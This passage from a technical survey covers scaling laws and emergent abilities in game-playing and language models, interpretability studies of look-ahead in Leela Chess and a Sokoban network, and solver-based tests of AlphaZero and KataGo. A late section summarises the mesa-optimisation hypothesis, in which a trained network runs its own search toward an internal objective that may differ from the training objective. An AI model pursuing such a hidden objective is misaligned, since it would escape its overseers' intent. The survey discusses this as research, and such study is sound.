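A network twice the size of its opponent's should therefore score about 65%, and one with twice the training computation about 59%. The third exponent is the ratio of the other two (0.55 / 0.88 is about 0.62), so a program with ten times the computation should use a network about four times as large.

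The agreement is striking because a Connect Four player has at most 7 moves to choose from and a Pentago player up to 288. Jones's data for Hex correspond to a computation exponent of about 1.3, which doesn't match either game, and Neumann and Gros can't explain the difference. The cause may be the game, or that Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width.

In both Connect Four and Pentago, the ratings followed a straight line until the programs came close to perfect play. But an average game lasts only 25 moves in Connect Four and 17 in Pentago, so programs have little chance to carry out a plan that takes 40 moves to succeed. Smooth growth in these games is therefore weaker evidence about long-range strategy than about playing strength.

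### Smooth growth that looks abrupt

Jones estimates that each tenfold increase in a Hex program's training computation adds 500 Elo points to its strength. By that estimate, a program that starts 1,000 points weaker than a fixed opponent would match it after two such increases.

| Training computation | Elo difference | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | -1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10× | -500 | 5% |
| 100× | 0 | 50% |
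| 1,000× | +500 | 95% |

Someone who judged the program only by 20-game matches would probably see it win no games at first, then one, then ten. It would seem to have learned the game between the second match and the third, although its rating rose by the same amount each time.

Long plans also turn a modest improvement in choosing single moves into a large improvement in success rate, even when the opponents' strength stays the same. If a plan works only when the program finds 20 correct moves in a row, and it finds each one with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability p^20. That is 1% when p is 0.80, 36% when p is 0.95 and 82% when p is 0.99.

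The calculation treats mistakes as independent, which they rarely are. A program that has learned the principle behind one move in a ladder will probably find the next move too, so its success would depend less on the plan's length.

The results do jump in both examples, but what the network has learned may have changed more gradually. A group of stones caught in a ladder is lost whether the defender went wrong on the third move or the nineteenth.

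### The dispute over language models

Language model researchers have argued since 2022 over whether abilities grow smoothly or in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. One of their examples is three-digit addition and subtraction, on which GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

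Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied with essentially the 20-move calculation. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of about p^L. When the researchers counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's sums instead of marking each sum right or wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing.

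Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred in tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

For overall strength, the game data support Schaeffer's view. The same Hex programs improve abruptly when measured by match score and steadily when measured by Elo. Elo is the standard scale and depends only on the odds of winning, so it is hard to dismiss as a scale picked to make the curve smooth. Wei's view has better evidence in individual skills. During AlphaZero's chess training, many concepts became detectable by probes within a short period. The probe scores were continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the result. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training,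 but this is harder to use as evidence because nobody published a measurement of it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* draws a similar conclusion about language models in its 2026 survey of the field. The choice of measure explains some reported jumps, but researchers have also seen continuous measures change sharply within single training runs.

### Whether a smooth rating can hide sudden skills

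A program's rating can appear to rise smoothly even if the program learns every skill suddenly. If it learned 100 separate skills, each in an instant and each worth 20 Elo points, at times spread evenly through training, its rating would rise by 2,000 points in 100 small steps. (Real skills would not add up so neatly.) After each step, it would score 53% against its previous version. Even over 1,024 games between the two, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, so a single step would barely stand out from chance.

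In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for hidden steps in how small language models learn. They split the total error into the errors on individual examples, then split each of those by the direction of change in the network's weights. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their individual error curves was enough to show which digit each one involved. Grouping them by the finer split also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves had hidden.

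The jumps can also come at random times. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different time in each run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the small ones never did. Each jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint could do most of the task.

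Random variation between training runs can also make ability appear to jump as networks get larger. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition hundreds of times and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many network sizes, the runs formed two groups, successes and failures, which remained separate even under a continuous measure of performance. A researcher who trains only one network of each size therefore sees a jump when one size fails and the next succeeds, but over hundreds of runs the share of successes rises gradually. The one real threshold was a minimum size below which no run succeeded, and it was well below the size at which most runs did.

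This counts against both sides of the dispute. Each network either learned the skill or didn't, as Wei's side would expect, but the chance of learning it changed smoothly with size.

The scaling experiments on games could easily have missed a split between successful and failed runs. Jones reported the best result at each amount of computation, and Neumann and Gros fitted their size law to averages over six runs. Either method would turn such a split into a smooth line.

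The one fairly direct comparison uses Jones's strongest Hex network, which Lovering and colleagues tested for bridges and other concepts. The rating in each of Jones's training runs follows a rough S-shape with no spikes, yet in this network's run most of the progress on the concept tests came after the halfway point. That suggests that individual skills can follow a different course from the rating. It can't establish that the skills appeared suddenly, because the tests were pass-or-fail and Jones spaced the checkpoints further and further apart, leaving a lot of training between any two of the later ones.

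### Frequent positions and Zipf's law

If skills do arrive one by one, something has to spread them out over training. A theory of language models that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 suggests that it is how often each skill is needed. In the theory, a network learns separate pieces of knowledge in order of frequency, and its error on each piece drops sharply when it learns it. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, which says that the nth most common item in a collection occurs in proportion to

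1 / n^α,

with α often close to 1. Words in ordinary text follow this law, so the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Adding up many sharp drops with these frequencies gives a smooth power law.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) tested the theory on AlphaZero programs. Position frequencies in Connect Four and Pentago games followed Zipf's law, with an exponent α between 0.8 and 1.0. This happens because every game starts from the same position and then branches, so early positions recur often and most later ones are rare. Even games between random players showed the pattern, so it doesn't depend on strategy.

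In Connect Four, the networks' value estimates were closest to a perfect solver's results on the most frequent positions. The error increased as positions became rarer, and larger networks had lower errors. This is surprising because the frequent positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by calculation. It also seems to conflict with the idea that accurate judgement spreads backwards from the end of the game. The two can still be compatible, because these errors show how accurate the trained networks were, not which positions they learned first.

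The theory also predicts that if networks learn positions one at a time, the error should be low up to some rank and then jump, but it rose smoothly. Neumann and Gros think this is because positions are not independent pieces of knowledge, since one idea about the centre of the board helps in thousands of them. Testing for sudden learning would require sorting positions by the skill they need, and nobody has a complete list of those skills.

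### Larger networks that play worse

Ability can also fall as networks grow. Neumann and Gros trained programs on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players sow seeds around a board and capture them. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the programs had not reached perfect play.

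The proposed explanation begins with the shape of the game tree. In both games, players keep removing pieces, so the number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks. Many matches end in the same few nearly empty positions, which makes those positions unusually common in the training data. They matter little to playing strength, because a search can solve them with almost no help from the network.

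In Oware, larger networks judged these late positions better and the early ones worse. The largest network had at first improved on early positions, but late in training it got worse at them while it kept improving on the endings. Neumann and Gros suggest the following sequence:

1. The network learns the most frequent positions first, and these include the openings.
2. A large network has room to go on to less frequent positions, which in Oware are mostly late ones.
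3. The correct value of a late position hardly changes during training, because the game is already decided. The value of an early position keeps changing as the players improve.
4. The network holds on to the stable late values and loses some of what it had learned about the openings.

The measurements are evidence of forgetting, but its explanation remains a hypothesis. Removing all the late positions from training did not fix the problem in Oware, possibly because those positions overlap only partly with what the networks were learning too well. The pattern was also harder to see in Checkers. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted that the larger ones would play better.

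### How far the predictions reach

Outside two-player games, researchers usually have no Elo rating and rely on average reward. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) explain why average reward can rise unevenly as a program improves. In the shooting game *StarPilot*, a program has to learn to aim and dodge before it can score 5 or 10 points, but it needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20. They instead measure a program by the least computation needed to reach its score. The best programs lie on a straight line by definition under this measure, so it can't show whether ability grows smoothly, but it lets researchers compare network sizes.

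They also tested the effect of delay between actions and rewards in a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, spreading the credit for each reward over up to 256 steps. The longer horizon mostly shifted the relationship between computation and the best network size, leaving its exponent about the same. If that held for strategy games, long-range skill would take more computation to learn but follow the same kind of curve. However, the digits were independent of one another, so the task delayed credit without requiring the network to learn to plan.

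Performance can also appear to jump in reinforcement learning without tree search. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach targets and found that performance often jumped at particular network depths. With 4 layers, a humanoid robot fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze, it collapsed at the wall with 64 layers and vaulted over the wall with 256. The score counted only time spent near the target, so a robot that walked better but still fell short would get no credit. This may exaggerate the jumps, although the robots did move differently at different depths.

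A curve that fits the existing results well can still predict poorly beyond them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas for language models trained by reinforcement learning, one that eventually levels off and one that never does. It reports that both fit the measured range almost perfectly, but that their predictions were reliable up to about twice the measured computation in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning.

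Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, made predictions over a much longer range for *StarPilot* and *Craftax*, a survival game with several levels. They created Elo ratings by having programs play the same levels separately and counting the higher score as a win. A straight line fitted to these ratings was off by about 40 to 45 points at ten times the largest amount of computation used for the fit. At a hundred times that amount, it was about 80 points too high in both games, enough to predict a 61% score in an even match. Average reward was much harder to extrapolate.

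The straight line in *Craftax* doesn't show that the lead changed twice between a larger and a smaller network. The larger one was ahead with little training, fell behind with three times more computation, and regained the lead with about three times more again. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a change of strategy. The programs first learned to fight enemies, then found that entering the dungeon earned more reward, and stopped fighting while they learned to get in. A program that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a larger network, and the smaller one could play more of the game for the same computation.

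For this reason, Zheng and colleagues suspect that no single scaling law holds in every environment. They tested one learning method without search and left programs that plan ahead to later work.

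## Interventions inside the network: whether it plans ahead without a search

Playing strength doesn't show whether a raw network that plays well in a single pass relies on a huge collection of stored patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or works out future moves inside its layers.

The claim that a network plans ahead can mean three different things. The first is that it represents future moves, so they can be read from its activations. The second is that it uses these representations, so changing them would change its choice of move. The third and strongest is that it runs a general search: in any position, it follows several lines of play, evaluates where each one leads and picks the best. Probes can support only the first claim, so researchers test the other two with interventions, which change the network's internal activity.

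### Three interventions on one chess position

Most of this work on chess uses one version of Leela Chess Zero's network, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token. It learned by imitating searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Every square has its own list of activations, and each of the 15 layers updates all 64 lists. Information moves between squares through 24 attention heads in each layer. A move's score depends only on the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

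*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a puzzle in which White has one winning move. White puts a knight on g6, Black must capture it with the h-pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the rook move is the third. Anyone who considered only the first move would see White losing a knight.

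Activation patching shows which squares hold the information that the network needs to find the knight move:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives the knight move.
2. Change one detail of the board so that the knight move no longer wins, and run the network on the altered board. In this puzzle the change is on h6, on the same file as the rook's destination.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square, say h4, with those from the altered board.
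4. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, h4 held information at that layer that the network needed.

The alteration has to be subtle, or patching will mostly reveal simple pattern recognition. Jenner and colleagues therefore filtered alterations using a much smaller Leela network, accepting one only if it cut the probability the large network gave the winning move to below 10% while hardly lowering the small network's odds for that move.

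Ablation removes something instead of replacing it. In this puzzle, a researcher could set to zero only the attention weight that carries information from h4 to g6. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. To test whether caution stops a network from sacrificing the knight, a researcher could add a direction that reduces the influence of king safety and check whether the knight move becomes more likely.

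Researchers usually report an intervention's effect as a change in log odds, log(p / (1 - p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.5 lowers that probability from 50% to 18%.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept 22,500. They discarded every puzzle in which the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, and kept only those in which the large network gave each of them at least 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. The remaining puzzles were hard and had a forced solution that the large network had found.

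In these puzzles, the landing square of the third move was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no obvious role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the example, it is the altered square h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle ones and g6 near the end, as if the network first processed the change, then its effect on the rook move, and then its effect on the knight move.

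The twelfth attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single weight linking those two squares, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

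Other heads seem to work out where a piece could move from its future square. The researchers inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads that follow a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. In longer puzzles, they blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would be standing there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

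A probe also predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the researchers trained it on a network with random weights. The high accuracy depends on how they chose the puzzles, because the third move is predictable only if the opponent's reply is forced and the network has found the solution.

The interventions are good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move, but it is less clear that it calculates the move. A strong human player might recognise this mating pattern at a glance, and a network that had memorised the pattern might store it on h4 too. The piece-movement heads are evidence against pure memorisation, because the network seems to use a general rule about how rooks move, even for a rook that has not yet arrived. Still, there may be no sharp line between recalling a three-move pattern and calculating three moves ahead.

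The puzzles are also an unusual sample. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects are weaker in the other 17%. Even when the reply landed on a different square, patching that square had little effect, which is odd if the network works through the moves in order. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter.

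### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move poorly, though better than probes on a network with random weights, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

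The results varied widely with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The fifth move's square mattered a great deal if the opponent had just captured on the square of the third move, and hardly at all if the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. Cruz found similar patterns for the third and seventh moves and suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for moves at different distances ahead. Such reuse would be more like a procedure than a list of memorised positions, but a general procedure shouldn't depend so heavily on which side captures and on which square.

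Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines of play. Corrupting the squares that belonged to one line often made the network switch to the other. We would expect this from a search that compares two lines, but also from a network that scores each first move separately, because lowering one move's score leaves the other with the highest score.

The look-ahead found in Leela covers at most seven moves in forcing tactical positions. Strategic choices can take dozens of moves to produce an advantage, and in quiet positions the opponent has many reasonable replies. This look-ahead therefore can't account for most of Leela's long-range judgement, which must rest largely on learned values for certain features of a position.

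### Solutions that the last layers override

A network can also find the right move and then play another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read off the move that the same Leela network would play if it stopped after each layer, by switching off everything the later layers add and passing what was left to the network's usual output stage. The last three layers raised the network's rating from 1,117 to 2,268. Yet in many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at a middle layer but no longer the top choice at the end.

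The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate.

Look-ahead still worked in these positions. Patching the third move's square and removing the single attention weight in layer 12 both had the same kind of effect as in solved puzzles. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79%, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The override seems to happen very late, since the right answer still ranked first in 63% of the forgotten puzzles just before the final feed-forward step, the last computation before the output stage.

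To find out what changed in the last layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. For a concept c from Stockfish's handwritten scoring formula, such as king safety, they calculated

Σ_m π(m) · [c(s_m) - c(s)],

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives move m, s is the current position and s_m is the position after the move. The sum is the average change in king safety if one draws a move from that layer's policy. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

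If this caution causes the override, steering against it should bring the solutions back. The most effective setting, at layer 13, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions recovered far fewer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same setting but failed 129 that it had solved before.

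This is strong evidence that a preference for safe play affects the final choice, but it doesn't prove that steering only uncovered answers the network already had. With the same setting, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles in which no layer had found the correct move. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so some of the improvement probably came from making the network more aggressive.

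Training did not favor the cautious moves. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of visits on average. Such positions were probably absent from the training games, so the network applied a habit that works in ordinary positions to exceptional ones. This is another example of the problem of unvisited positions, although here the network had partly computed the right answer. In a real game, a long enough search usually still finds the move, but it needs more simulations because the last layer gives the move a low prior.

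The forgotten puzzles are also evidence against the idea that the network's policy comes from a general search. In 97% of them, the same network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Looking one move ahead and comparing these two estimates would have been enough to prefer the correct move.

### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network called BT4. They approximated each of its layers with a simpler version in which only a few units, called features, are active at once. Many features have a clear meaning, such as "squares that an enemy rook defends along its row". They switched features off one at a time to find which ones most influenced a given move.

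The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by 7% of their combined total on average, or roughly 13 out of each 100. The overlap fell to 1.6% when the network was confident and rose to 8.4% when it rated the two moves about equally. In confident positions, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, and later features for the other move by 2%.

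The network assesses its candidate moves largely in parallel. This falls short of a search, which also has to follow the replies to each move. The network's design already encourages separate pathways, since it scores each move from the squares where that move starts and ends.

Lin and colleagues examined one position in detail. White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture with 35.8%. The mate works because a white bishop protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook doesn't defend that square. Three interventions tested whether the network takes such facts into account:

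- Steering strongly against three features that carry the bishop's control of h7 cut the probability of the mating move to 0.7%.
- Copying the "rook defends this square" feature onto h7 cut it to 9.3%.
- Switching off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised it to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect.

The network uses relevant facts about attack and defence and combines them in ways that make sense to a chess player. But a one-move search using the rules would have found the mate, whatever stood on g2. Lin and colleagues think the network overrates defensive considerations here, much as Sandmann and colleagues found in their network. They chose this single position as an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens.

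### Sokoban networks that never learned from a search

Leela's look-ahead may be a compressed copy of the searches it learned from, so a network that never had a search to imitate is a better test of whether reinforcement learning alone can produce planning. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained such a network on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network learned only from rewards and was "model-free", meaning it had no built-in or separately learned model for predicting the results of its moves. It kept a memory from one step to the next and passed each board through its three layers three times before acting.

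After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels, against 84% for a rival program designed to simulate future moves. Although it had trained on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out as a grid, did not improve with the extra steps.

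Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, saying that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. This behaviour suggests planning, but finding out whether the network forms plans requires examining its internal activity.

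Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set a stricter test, which required the network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets.

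The network builds these routes gradually, several at a time, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes became more accurate over five steps in which the network was made to wait. In some levels, the network first formed a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The evidence that it evaluates its plans comes mostly from such examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

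To test whether the network acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step along the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they intervened with directions from untrained probes.

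| Layer altered | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The study also probed one checkpoint for every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. The network reliably benefited from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This is some of the best evidence that an unprogrammed planning ability develops together with an internal representation that supports it.

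### How the Sokoban network extends a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations the size of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high activation on a square means that the player or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. The plan develops in four stages:

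1. The first weights to process the board mark a square or two next to each box and each target.
2. Other weights copy an activation to the next square in the same direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker connections allow the route to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which makes room for another route.
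4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 points. Part of that difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered the share by 41.3 points. The researchers also strengthened the route-copying weights by a factor of 1.4, which enabled the network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of weights in four other training runs.

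This procedure resembles a search in that it builds several partial routes, drops those that fail and chooses between the rest. But it relies on a route in Sokoban being a chain of neighbouring squares, which a network with a grid-shaped memory can extend one square at a time. A chess move can change which moves are possible all over the board, so this method would not carry over to chess. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

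### The learned-optimisation hypothesis

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed that training might produce networks that carry out their own search. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A mesa-optimiser is a learned network that does this. Good results alone don't make a system an optimiser, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Their main concern is that a mesa-optimiser's internal objective could differ from the one used in training.

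They also offer a simple model of when training would favour such a network. Suppose training can spend a total effort P on N different situations, each of which needs its own solution. Giving the network the ability to do an amount x of searching for itself costs f(x) of that effort. The effort that goes into each situation is then

(P - f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and an ability worth x = 5 uses up 100 of it. With 10 situations, each gets 100 without the ability and 95 with it, so stored answers are better. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 14, so learning to search is better. Chess and Go have so many positions that learned search is better under this model. However, Hubinger and colleagues add that a built-in tree search reduces the need for the network to learn one. They also expect memory to help learned search, because it gives a network more time to finish a calculation.

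The results fit this picture reasonably well. The clearest planning so far is in a Sokoban network with a memory and no built-in search. Leela's network, which has a fixed number of layers and normally plays with a tree search, has a more limited look-ahead that its last layers can overrule. But these networks differ in too many ways to show which factor is responsible. Testing the effect of the built-in search would mean training two otherwise identical chess networks, one with tree search and one without, and comparing their look-ahead.

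Taufeeque and colleagues say that their Sokoban network settles the question of whether mesa-optimisers that act towards goals exist. The network does plan, but whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser depends on what counts as an internal objective, and they acknowledged that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition. The network's path activations behave somewhat like estimates of how good a move is, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. However, they don't reflect a route's length, although the training reward penalises every step. The network takes short routes mainly because they connect first.

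The evidence shows that Leela's network represents future moves and uses them, at least in tactical puzzles with a forced solution. It doesn't show that the network performs a general search, and the missed checkmates suggest that any such search would be unreliable. None of the chess studies traced look-ahead through training checkpoints, so it is unknown whether look-ahead appeared abruptly or grew along with playing strength. The studies also concentrated on tactical positions. The same methods would be harder to apply to quiet positions, which often have no single correct third move to patch.

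## Tests against perfect play and hostile opponents

Sandmann and colleagues could tell that Leela's network had overridden winning moves because each of their puzzles had a known answer. Ordinary matches don't come with known answers, and a rating is based on wins and losses against particular opponents, so a mistake lowers it only if one of those opponents exploits it. ELF OpenGo beat professionals even though it misread ladders, and a Hex program can fill useless cells and still win.

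Two other tests are stricter. In a small game, or a simple enough position in a large one, a solver can work out the best moves exactly, and researchers can check the program's choices against them. Where no solver exists, they can train an opponent only to beat that program. Exploitability is the most that any opponent could gain against a player, beyond the result of perfect play by both sides. A successful attack proves that the program's exploitability is at least as high as the attacker's gain, but a failed attack proves much less because a better attacker may exist.

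### Nim, Chomp and Connect Four

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows a simple rule. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, so every column has two 1s and the player to move is losing. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the player to move can win by taking one counter from the 7. Because one counter can reverse the result, a network gets little help from noticing that a position looks like a familiar one.

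Zhou and Riis argued in 2022 that AlphaZero-style programs struggle with games like this. According to Kong, Ram and Yu's summary of the argument in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), these programs can become "champions" without becoming "experts", because the correct strategy depends on the whole position in a way that self-play rarely reveals.

Kong and colleagues tested this on Connect Four and on Chomp, a relative of Nim. Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. The solver gives each position s a Grundy number,

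g(s) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away.

The player to move is losing exactly when the Grundy number g(s) is 0, so a correct move leaves the opponent on 0. The poisoned corner alone has Grundy number 0. A row or column of two squares has 1, because its only safe move leads to 0. An L of three squares has 0, because its safe moves all lead to positions with 1. On a full 2 × 2 board, the winning move is therefore to take the square diagonally opposite the poisoned corner, which leaves the L.

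The same strategy wins on any square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves from one to the other. Rectangular boards have no known rule this simple. AlphaZero followed the perfect strategy in its games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, but it failed on boards one square longer on one side.

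The table shows how often its moves matched the solver's, both in its own games and in positions reached by random moves. It also includes results for a second version, which learned from the solver during training.

| Game | Standard, own games | Standard, random positions | Solver-taught, own games | Solver-taught, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 61% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
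| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47% | 40% | 100% | 83% |
| Connect Four | 79% | 59% | 85% | 77% |

The standard program played 60 games in each setting and made at least one mistake in every game. In Chomp, its first move was always a mistake. The solver-taught version played perfectly in 34 of 60 games on the smaller Chomp board and in all 60 on the larger one, but in none of its Connect Four games.

The second version uses the same search and self-play as the first but adds one term to the loss, the cross-entropy between the network's policy and a target that puts nearly all the probability on the solver's best moves. This was enough to produce perfect games of Chomp, so the network was evidently able to represent much better play than self-play had taught it. However, on the larger board it still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions, even though it made no mistakes in its own games.

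One possible cause is the game results used to train the value. In Connect Four, the player to move went on to win 14% of the positions that the solver scored as lost, because the opponent missed the win. Each of these results trained the network to rate a losing position as good. The solver-taught version had the same problem in Connect Four (17%), so bad labels can't explain the whole difference between the two versions.

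Riis suggested in 2024 that a network might learn Nim if it saw several recent positions instead of one, since the changes between them contain useful information. Kong and colleagues tried this in Chomp by showing a network the last three boards, but it did not help, perhaps because a Chomp move can remove a large block at once.

The experiments were fairly small, with three training runs per setting, and Kong and colleagues graded the programs only against solvers, so the results don't show that any of them was superhuman. The gap in Connect Four would probably shrink with more training, since Neumann and Gros's programs came close to perfect play in that game. It's less clear that more training would shrink the gap in rectangular Chomp.

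### Go endgames with known answers

No solver can handle a full game of Go. But late in a game, the board can split into separate small fights, and a solver can work out each fight and combine the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used this kind of solver to grade KataGo on 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each puzzle, White can win by half a point.

KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of the puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of visits, up to 102,400, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, almost all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits and later dropped it for a losing one. The network gave winning and losing moves nearly the same value there, so more searching mostly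 added evaluations that didn't distinguish between them.

Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from 126 easier positions, most of which offered several winning moves. With 500 visits a move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games. A human opponent would probably have missed most of the chances that the solver took, so KataGo's mistakes would not have shown up in its rating.

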